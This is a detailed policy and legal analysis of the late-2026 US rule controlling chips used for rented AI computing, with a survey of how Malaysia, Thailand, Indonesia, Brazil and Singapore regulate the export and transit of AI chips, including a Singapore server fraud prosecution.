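Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy H200s could usually rent them. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives results over a network and never takes possession of a chip, so nothing has been exported. BIS treated known support for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence differently, and warned cloud companies about it in May 2025. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that firms such as Singapore's Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese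 technology companies.

The new § 744.24 controls the chips used for rented computing, without declaring the rental itself an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Indirect access also counts, such as when a broker in Singapore rents the machines and passes the capacity on to a customer in Shanghai. The control covers chips, servers and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

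#### Working out the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. If the chips are identical:

Aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (The H200 has the same processor with more memory, and the slightly higher figure given for it earlier comes from rounding.)

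12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give Chinese customers 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, worth around $28 million at the H200 server price used earlier. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
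| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure uses Nvidia's 17,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion at 4 bits for running finished models, which would raise the TPP to 200,000 and lower the number to 61. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72, so a single rack has a total TPP of either 10,080,000 or 14,400,000. Whether one rack needs a licence depends on how much of the higher figure comes from shortcuts that the TPP formula excludes, as it does sparsity.

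The threshold is low by current standards as a limit on training, but not trivial. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, about half of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The leading models of 2026 need far more. Because TPP measures speed rather than total computation, the threshold is, on its face, stricter on a customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend than on one who rents 700 for three years.

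#### Linked data centres

A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading one cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them operate as one by pooling machines, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore. Each site is under the limit at 6,332,800 TPP, but if the sites are linked, their combined 12,665,600 TPP exceeds it.

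How to count several customers is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its preamble to access for "an entity" in the singular, while Morrison Foerster writes of companies in the plural. If ten Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s at one site, the first reading suggests ten small totals and the second suggests one total of 15,832,000. A cautious operator would add them up. The firm thinks the industry should comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation, and it suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate.

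#### When the use changes later

A licence requirement can arise years after chips are sold, because the buyer's customers may change. Suppose a Japanese company buys 1,000 H200s for local customers and expects no Chinese clients. The seller needs no licence. Two years later, the buyer signs a contract to rent 800 of the chips to a developer in Hangzhou. The buyer now needs a licence itself, even though the chips will stay where they are.

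The legal basis is the US definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. BIS can regulate a service that it has said is not an export by treating the new contract as a transfer of the chips. The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A company that buys a second-hand data centre therefore needs to know what its tenants use the chips for.

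The usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not remove the licence requirement either. Suppose a foreign firm sells a complete modular data centre for $50 million, containing $10 million of controlled accelerators made in Arizona. Controlled US content is 20% of the value, below the normal 25% limit. But under § 744.24 the accelerators stay controlled inside the larger product, so a company that knows about the prohibited use still needs a licence to move the data centre.

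#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social-media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts these systems because, it says, they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption also covers data centres abroad that serve ordinary shopping and video apps for Chinese companies.

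The exception is hard to police because it depends on what software the chips run. An H200 that ranks videos can also train a language model, and several of China's biggest operators of recommender systems, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also develop leading AI models. Switching a chip from ranking videos to training a language model is a change of end use and would require a licence above the threshold. However, the data-centre operator would first have to notice the switch, and many cloud contracts give customers privacy about what they run.

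#### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The 90 days include the time BIS takes to process the application. Data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Losing future supplies is a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, but less serious for one that planned to run its existing servers until they wore out.

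### How BIS reviews an application

BIS can still approve a re-export that needs a licence, and the chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default, and the applicant has to give it an unusual reason to approve. Case-by-case review has no default outcome.

The January 2026 rule moved some chips for China from the first policy to the second. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, is only just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

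The Bureau of Industry and Security attaches many conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users with headquarters or parent companies in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no Chinese owner must test a sample of the chips in the United States.

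BIS expected the change to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems too short given the conditions.

Re-exports of the same chips, as in the earlier example of an H200 flown from Taiwan, still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company's chances therefore depend less on the chip than on how the company gets to use it:

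| How a Chinese company would use 1,000 H200s | US review policy |
| --- | --- |
| Buys them for a site in China, shipped from the United States | Case by case, if the conditions are met |
| Buys them for a site in China, shipped from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
| Buys them for its own site in Japan | Presumption of denial |
| Rents them from a Japanese company's site in Japan | Case by case, under § 744.24 |

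The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not say in its explanation of the January rule why re-exports are treated differently, but the rule's conditions suggest that inspection is one reason. An American laboratory and US customs officers can examine a chip that passes through the United States, but not one that flies directly from Taipei to Shanghai. This is a reasonable justification, although BIS could in principle have approved laboratories in Taiwan. Tariff revenue is probably another reason, since the 25% tariff applies only to chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

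The different treatment of a Chinese company's sites at home and abroad is harder to defend. If the worry is that the Chinese military might use the chips, a data centre in Osaka seems safer than one in Shanghai, because Japanese officials can visit it. The best explanation may be that BIS wanted a single, visible channel for these sales with a cap on volume, and purchases by foreign subsidiaries would have bypassed it.

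### The case for the November rule, and the objections

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) defended the November rule mainly as a way to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own a large cluster of advanced chips, it is hard to see why renting the same cluster in Malaysia would be safe. BIS warns of models that could help develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage or sabotage, steal algorithms, or spread disinformation. (Following an executive order, the rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout.) ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, argued that the existing physical controls left China free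 to use American technology through the cloud.

Renting out computing power is easier to stop than exporting hardware, because a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer but can't easily recover a server from Shenzhen. This gives some support to case-by-case review, which BIS adopted for rented computing. It is a weaker argument against having any control, because a model trained on rented chips still exists after the contract ends.

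Critics have also questioned the choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists it among the rule's open questions, along with enforcement capacity and compliance costs. In its summary of the rule, BIS cites diversion risk to justify the list but gives no figures or comparison with other countries. Southeast Asia's inclusion is easy to understand, given the data centres built there for Chinese customers, but Brazil's is less so. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but it could still publish criteria. Without them, a government that wants its country off the list doesn't know what to change, and a company planning a data centre in a neighbouring country can't judge how likely that country is to be added.

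The sharpest legal dispute is over data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. Morrison Foerster write that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deployments. If they were lawful, the 90-day deadline is a new condition on an existing business, but otherwise the operators and their suppliers could face penalties for years of past conduct.

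The record favours the operators on rented computing itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had twice taken the position that rented computing was not subject to the EAR, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that earlier US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS also described the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing ones did not extend that far. But its advisory opinions dealt with the service and would not protect every operator. One that was secretly a Chinese subsidiary, or that lied to its supplier about who would own the chips, could have broken the older rules on shipping them. A fair investigation would need to separate such operators from companies that openly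 did what BIS had told them was allowed.

Compliance costs will be unevenly distributed. The 12,000,000 threshold applies only to the end-use control, not to the destination requirement. Unless an exception applies, a Malaysian university that wants a single eight-chip server needs a licence, just as a company building a 10,000-chip cluster does. A large cloud company already has lawyers who trace ownership, and one with an American parent may not need the destination licence at all. A small local operator has to hire that expertise or buy computing time from a large company. Some of the expense pays for information about who owns the customers, which sellers previously had little reason to collect. Requiring the same application for one server as for a thousand is harder to justify on security grounds.

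The way the administration produced the rule raises doubts about how BIS will apply it. BIS said in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by TechSpot, that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". McGuire inferred this from the wording of the press release, but there is other evidence of disagreement. The Treasury Secretary had publicly accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News reports that President Trump acknowledged tension between the departments and suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to protect relations with China.

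Much of the rule's effect depends on decisions BIS has yet to make, including which rental contracts to approve and whether to change the threshold after the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could approve most of them or very few. Until the first decisions come out, a data centre with a large Chinese customer has little basis for choosing between applying for a licence and ending the contract.

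## Moving chips through Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

A US licence authorises a re-export only under US law, so the Malaysian company in the running example must also follow Malaysian law to sell its H200 server abroad. Malaysian officers, unlike American ones, can stop the shipment at the port, but only on grounds that Malaysian law gives them. Malaysia has an order written specifically for AI chips. Thailand and Brazil rely on laws about weapons of mass destruction, and Indonesia has no general law on strategic goods.

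### The Strategic Trade Act 2010

Malaysia adopted its law partly because of a nuclear scandal. In 2003 officials searched a ship bound for Libya and found uranium centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. The factory's owner said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The following year the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction, including goods that only pass through its territory.

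Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* covered "the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of strategic items". Broadly, goods are in transit under the Act if they leave on the same ship or aircraft that brought them, and transshipped if they are moved to another one.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act requires an export permit for goods on the Strategic Items List, which includes arms and many dual-use goods, whoever the buyer is. Section 12 also contains a catch-all control, a power to require a permit for unlisted goods because of their suspected end use or end user. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) runs the system through its Strategic Trade Secretariat, and customs and other agencies help enforce it. The Act does not control imports, so a data centre in Johor can import a thousand H200s without notifying the secretariat.

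### The July 2025 directive on AI chips

On 14 July 2025 the ministry applied the catch-all power to advanced AI chips. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers anyone who intends to export or transship the chips or bring them in transit, including freight forwarders and intermediaries. They must notify the secretariat at least 30 days before shipment if they know or reasonably suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do.

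The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main chip category, 3U090, mirrors the US entry 3A090. It has the same TPP and performance-density thresholds, so it covers the H200, which is well above them. It also covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, because the exemption for chips not meant for data centres stops at 4,800. Category 4U090 covers computers that contain such chips, and further codes cover servers that also have features such as encryption.

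Some of those further codes are odd. For example, 4A003.u covers powerful computers "specified in 4A003" of the Strategic Items List, but those computers already need a permit even without any suspicion. Baker McKenzie therefore advises exporters to check the main list as well as the directive.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. If the Johor company wants to ship ten used H200 servers to a buyer in Jakarta on 1 March 2027, it first compares the chips' specifications with the directive's list, then emails a completed AI Chip Assessment form to the secretariat by 30 January. The form covers the chip model and quantity, the end user, the intended use, the route and the final destination. The company must also declare whether the end user is military, whether anyone has sanctioned it, and whether the country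 of origin has authorised the re-export.

The secretariat assesses the form and emails the company to say whether it needs a permit. If it does, the company must obtain one before shipping. Neither the directive nor the guideline sets a deadline for the ministry's reply, so the company can't treat the lack of a reply by day 31 as permission. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme may apply for a permit that covers several shipments, though the ministry decides these requests case by case.

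The permit application must include the manufacturer's export control classification and a re-export licence from the "originating countries". This gives American decisions some force in Malaysian procedure, since an exporter that BIS has turned down can't supply the licence. The wording is imprecise, because an H200 made in Taiwan originates in Taiwan, but the ministry presumably wants the American licence. The guideline's checklist is clearer and lists "The US Re-export License (if applicable)".

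### When the 30-day notice is compulsory

Notification is a legal duty, and the penalties for ignoring it include prison. Giving notice does not entitle anyone to ship.

The directive applies to advanced AI chips regardless of origin, as Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out. The ministry encouraged the common mistake that it covers only American chips by referring to "high-performance AI chips of US origin" in its announcement, which Bernama, the state news agency, reported. A control on US-origin chips, read literally, would miss every H200 made in Taiwan. The directive covers those, as well as Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of more than 12,000.

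It is less clear whether every exporter of such chips has to give notice. Lawyers at Rahmat Lim read the directive and section 12 as requiring it only where the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. But in its guideline, the ministry tells anyone whose product meets the technical specification, or who can't work out whether it does, to submit the form, without mentioning suspicion at that step.

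The table applies both readings to H200s leaving, or staying in, a data centre in Johor.

| What the Johor company does | US licence? | Notice under the directive's text? | Form under the guideline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells servers to a Chinese institute it suspects of missile work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sells servers to a shopping company in Hangzhou, with no sign of weapons work | Yes | No | Yes |
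| Sells servers to a Japanese company serving local customers | No | No | Yes |
| Sells servers to a new user in Kuala Lumpur | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps 1,000 H200s and rents them all to a Shanghai company | Yes | No | No |

The lawyers' reading is probably stronger in court, because a guideline that explains an offence can't ordinarily widen it. A cautious exporter will send the form anyway, since it takes little effort and the ministry wants it.

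The second row shows the directive's main weakness in supporting US policy. The United States restricts advanced chips for nearly all Chinese buyers, while Malaysia's catch-all power depends on a link to weapons of mass destruction. The definition is broader than it first appears, because selling chips for an innocent purpose to a company that also supplies a missile programme could count as a transaction with someone engaged in restricted activity. But an ordinary Chinese internet company would fall outside it unless the exporter had some reason for suspicion.

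### Penalties, the WTO filing and the unfinished reform

MITI's guideline gives these maximum penalties for failing to comply with section 12(1) where the goods are not arms:

| Circumstances | Individual | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | RM20 million fine |
| Unintentional or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | RM10 million fine |

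The lower row may seem to contradict a duty that depends on knowledge or suspicion. It makes sense if an exporter had reasonable grounds to suspect something but never put them together. The ministry's warning signs include large orders from newly formed companies, shell companies as buyers, and goods going to a free zone with no clear onward destination. (The directive applies inside free zones too.)

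RM20 million is roughly $5 million, or the price of about 16 H200 servers. A company moving hundreds of servers might treat such a fine as a business expense, so the threat of prison for the people involved probably matters more. Some cases may never reach a court. MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) describes a 2017 amendment that lets the minister, with the public prosecutor's approval, make offences "compoundable", meaning an offender can pay to settle instead of standing trial.

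In July 2026 Malaysia notified the chip measure to the World Trade Organization. The WTO's database (2026) classifies it as "non-automatic licensing", meaning officials may refuse permission. WTO rules generally forbid export restrictions, so Malaysia cited the exceptions for security and for protecting life and health, along with Resolution 1540. The filing informs trading partners of the measure, but it does not show that the WTO has approved it or settle which exporters have to give notice.

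The ministry has also been trying to reform the Act. Baker McKenzie's alert *Malaysia* reports 33 proposed amendments and five new provisions, including one on financing the spread of weapons. The ministry hoped to bring them into force on 1 January 2026 if the legislation passed in time, but it apparently did not. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* includes a 2025 amending regulation but no amending Act, and there is no public sign that one has since taken effect.

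Adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List would be a simpler change and might do more for chip enforcement, because every export of a listed chip would need a permit, including the sale to Hangzhou in the table. When the ministry announced the directive, it said it was considering this change and described the directive as a way to close gaps in the meantime. But the ministry's published list runs only to June 2025, the month before the directive.

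### November and December 2026

The November rule and the US decision to blacklist the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliates put these laws under pressure. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him explaining that if the company bought the chips for its own data centres, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use".

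This was a reasonable reading of the Act, because neither importing chips nor renting them out is a controlled activity, but it did not last as policy. The next day the ministry was trying to establish whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left lawfully, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) then reported a wider review of whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country and, if so, whether they had complied with Malaysian law. As of early December there was no public report of a charge under the chip directive.

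The government also put pressure on data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had communicated its requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that some of the 117 were still under construction, and that Malaysia wanted the US to clarify its licensing requirements and rules on providing services to third parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported on 24 November that an advisory was being prepared. A week later, the government had told operators not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers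 list* (2026).

The consequences for an operator that ignored this instruction are uncertain. The US Entity List has no force of its own in Malaysian law, and the Strategic Trade Act doesn't regulate the rental of computing power. But operators have commercial reasons to obey, because they need American chips and government goodwill for their projects. Banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled.

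On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He rejected similar restrictions on other countries' companies, and any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

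The condition that Anwar accepted is puzzling, because the November rule requires licences but does not reserve Malaysian output for American buyers. Anwar linked the condition to "existing agreements" with the US. His refusal conflicts with the rule less than it may seem, because the rule controls who receives the chips and leaves Malaysia free to decide who may invest there. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in Johor with Malaysia's approval, but it needs a US licence to install H200s there and will probably not get one.

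According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying on 6 December but said the situation was under control for now, and two ministers were to assess the impact.

### The missing customer records

Also on 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

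Customs officers receive a declaration for every lawful import, but it identifies goods mainly by tariff code, and the international codes for computers and their parts do not separate an H200 server from an ordinary one. The chip directive creates a record only when somebody gives notice that chips are leaving the country. Because someone planning to divert chips has no reason to give notice, the ministry hears mostly from careful and honest exporters.

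The United States may not have a complete list either. Its records of resold servers and those shipped from Taiwan have gaps, and until November 2026 most sales to ordinary Malaysian buyers needed no US licence. The new licences and reports will name future recipients, but someone would have to piece together the list of earlier ones from the records of chip designers, server builders and distributors. US law also limits what the Commerce Department may disclose from licence applications, though it can release information if it finds that disclosure is in the national interest.

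With a list, Malaysian inspectors could visit the importers and count servers. They could tell from an empty rack that something had moved, but they would need shipping records or serial numbers to trace it. On 18 November, Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of unlawful re-exports and wanted names and shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. American investigators may have such evidence in some cases but be unwilling to share it, especially if it comes from intelligence sources.

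Even with better records, Malaysian prosecutors could charge only Malaysian offences. Suppose customs officers prove that a trader in Penang sent fifty H200 servers to the shopping company in Hangzhou without a US licence. The trader has broken American law, but a Malaysian prosecutor would have to show reasonable grounds to suspect a weapons link or find another offence, such as a false customs declaration. Smugglers often lie on declarations, so that may be the easier case to win, but the charge would not apply to a trader who declared the sale openly.

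Johari's complaint to Washington is fair, though Malaysia could have collected much of this information itself. On 12 November, sixteen months after the chip directive, he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips. It wanted applicants to disclose who would operate each site, where it would be and how many processors they would bring in. Inspectors could then check sites against the numbers disclosed at the planning stage, but they would need regular updates to know whether the processors were still there.

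### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil do not appear to have published any order comparable to Malaysia's chip directive, and there are no public reports of any of them prosecuting someone for diverting AI chips.

| Country | Main law | Responsible agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand | Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act, 2019 | Department of Foreign Trade |
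| Indonesia | General trade and customs laws only | Ministry of Trade; customs service |
| Brazil | Law 9,112 on sensitive goods, 1995 | Interministerial commission on sensitive goods, supported by the science ministry |

Thailand's Act, in force since January 2020, is the closest to Malaysia's. It covers exports, re-exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, and includes a catch-all control. The Commerce Ministry issues the detailed rules as notifications, so a shipper has to check the current ones to learn which dual-use goods need a licence. Some large AI servers might need a licence because of their general computing speed. Otherwise, shipping an H200 from Bangkok to Shanghai would raise an issue under the Act mainly if someone had reason to connect the chip with weapons of mass destruction.

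American prosecutors have been more active on this route. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. No matching Thai prosecution is publicly known.

Indonesia has separate rules for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but no general list of dual-use goods and no catch-all power like Malaysia's. The Ministry of Trade can restrict exports under the 2014 Trade Law, and does so for many commodities, but it has no known restriction on AI chips. Customs law distinguishes cargo that stays on board from cargo that is unloaded and sent on, and customs officers can act against false declarations in either case. A trader who truthfully declares a shipment of H200s to China would apparently break no Indonesian export control, even if the shipment violated US law.

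A stronger Indonesian export law would also not have covered the best-known case there. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, to be used by the Shanghai company INF Tech. The chips stayed in Jakarta, so Indonesia had no re-export to control, and US law at the time generally allowed such rentals. At the B200's TPP of 36,000, those chips would have a combined TPP of 82.8 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule.

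Brazil's law is the oldest of the three. It defines dual-use goods broadly, as goods in general use that are relevant to war, but whether a good requires permission depends on official lists, which concentrate on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods. Brazil belongs to the international groups that coordinate nuclear and missile controls, but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries whose shared list covers computers and electronics. This probably helps explain why AI chips have no clear place in the Brazilian system.

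Penalties for violations involving listed goods include fines of up to twice the value of the deal and one to four years in prison. An exporter of H200s from São Paulo, or a carrier taking them through a Brazilian port, would normally face only ordinary customs procedures. For Brazilian officials to stop such a shipment, there would have to be a false declaration or a link to a listed weapons programme, or BIS would have to persuade Brazil to change its lists.

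## Moving chips through Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China

The distributor and the reseller in the running example both work in Singapore. Its export control law is much fuller than Indonesia's or Brazil's, but it has no equivalent of Malaysia's order on AI chips. Hong Kong's law resembles Singapore's but is stricter about cargo that only changes planes. Mainland China's law mostly covers exports of Chinese goods, but other Chinese rules can penalise a company for obeying American restrictions.

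### When Singapore requires a permit

The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* requires a permit from Singapore Customs to export, transship or bring in transit "strategic goods", which are military and dual-use goods that a minister lists by order. The Act also has a catch-all control for unlisted goods. Like Malaysia's, it applies only when there is a link to weapons of mass destruction.

The Act classifies goods by their paperwork as well as by how they move. As in Malaysia, goods are in transit if they stay on the ship or aircraft that brought them. Unloaded cargo counts as transshipped only if it travels under a through airway bill or similar document, which names no recipient in Singapore. Other goods leaving the country are exports. The reseller's server in the example originally came to a Singapore distributor, so sending it to Malaysia counts as an export.

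Singapore requires a permit for every export of a listed item, but its rules are looser for cargo passing through. Feroz (2025), in *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, explains that transshipment and transit always need a permit if the goods are on either of two shorter lists, or if someone knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. Other strategic goods need a permit if they stay in a free trade zone, an area where cargo can wait without clearing customs, for more than 21 days after arriving by air or 45 days after arriving by sea. Moving them from one free trade zone to another also requires a permit, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

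#### Is an AI server on the list?

Singapore's control list, in force since December 2025, follows the EU's 2024 dual-use list, as Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025) explains. That EU list has no entry like 3A090. It does have an older entry for powerful computers, 4A003, with a threshold of 70 "weighted teraflops". The score counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long:

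Score = number of processors × trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a kind of supercomputer chip, and 0.3 for others. Nvidia's specifications give the H200 34 trillion such operations per second, so an eight-chip server appears to exceed the threshold even at the lower weight:

8 × 34 × 0.3 = 81.6

The B300, a newer Nvidia chip that is much faster at AI work, performs only about 1.25 trillion operations per second at 64 bits. Eight of them score 3, or 9 at the higher weight. Weather models and nuclear simulations need 64-bit precision, but AI models mostly use much shorter numbers, so Nvidia gave up most of the B300's 64-bit speed. Singapore's list therefore seems to cover the older AI server but not the newer, better one, unless another entry applies, such as the one for encryption.

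For transshipment, the shorter list matters as well. The version in Singapore Customs' *Singapore's Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020) did not include 4A003, and the 2025 changes left the scope of the regulations alone. If nobody added the entry in between, the rules work like this for an H200 server with no suspected weapons link:

| What happens to the server | Singapore's term | Permit? |
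| --- | --- | --- |
| A Singapore distributor imports it and a reseller sends it to Malaysia | Export | Yes |
| It arrives by air and leaves on another aircraft after three days | Transshipment | No |
| It arrives by air and leaves after 30 days | Transshipment | Yes |
| It arrives by sea and leaves after 30 days | Transshipment | No |
| It stays on the aircraft | Transit | No |

Traders must apply for a permit at least five working days before the goods are loaded, or before they arrive if they are in transit. In *Individual Permit*, Singapore Customs asks, where applicable, for an export licence from the originating or supplying country, or confirmation that no re-transfer controls apply. As in Malaysia, American decisions therefore have some influence over a local permit.

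Much of Singapore's chip trade, however, involves goods that never enter the country. The foreign minister told parliament that Nvidia had booked 22% of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore, but that only 1% of its total sales physically came there (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). On those figures, customs officers could not inspect about 95% of the goods sold through Singapore. The Act regulates brokering, but unless a weapons link is suspected, its brokering list covers only certain military goods. A Singapore company can therefore arrange a sale of H200s from Taiwan to Malaysia without Singapore's permission, though it may well need a US licence.

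### The 2025 advisory on advanced semiconductors

Singapore enforces UN sanctions but not the unilateral sanctions of other countries. Singapore Customs tells companies to assess their exposure to such measures themselves and take legal advice. The agency and the trade ministry applied this policy to chips in their *Joint Advisory* (April 2025), adding that the government "does not condone" businesses deliberately using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

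The law firm Reed Smith, in *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries' export controls*, reads the advisory to mean that the authorities expect compliance to extend beyond Singapore's own controls. That fairly describes what they want, but the advisory creates no new offence and no duty to notify anyone. It encourages companies to screen customers, look for odd shipping routes and hire lawyers. The only threat of punishment is for "fraudulent or dishonest practices to evade export controls that they are subject to", under existing law.

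If a Singapore reseller ships a server to China in breach of US law, with a Singapore permit and without lying to anyone, it has done what the government says it doesn't condone but has not obviously committed a crime in Singapore. The advisory applies to "all our trading partners", so a trader who used a Singapore company to evade China's rare-earth controls would also be ignoring it.

In a later circular, Singapore Customs (2025) told traders to declare full and accurate product information so that officials would know more about the cargo moving through the country. This information includes the supplier's or manufacturer's name and the end use, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Customs Issues Circular on Full Declaration of Product Information*. The declarations could help investigators compare what a buyer told its supplier with what it told customs.

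### The server fraud case

Singapore's best-known chip case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers going to Malaysia. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

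As Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors accuse the Aperia executives of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. They accuse Li of falsely telling Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others.

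Preliminary investigations traced servers from Dell and Super Micro that may have contained Nvidia AI chips to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under US export control and that Malaysia might not be their final destination. Public accounts of the case don't establish where the servers ended up.

In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer. In July they added money-laundering charges against the three Aperia executives, a fraudulent-trading charge against Li, and charges against four companies. Police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. None of the four individuals had entered a plea by 1 July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

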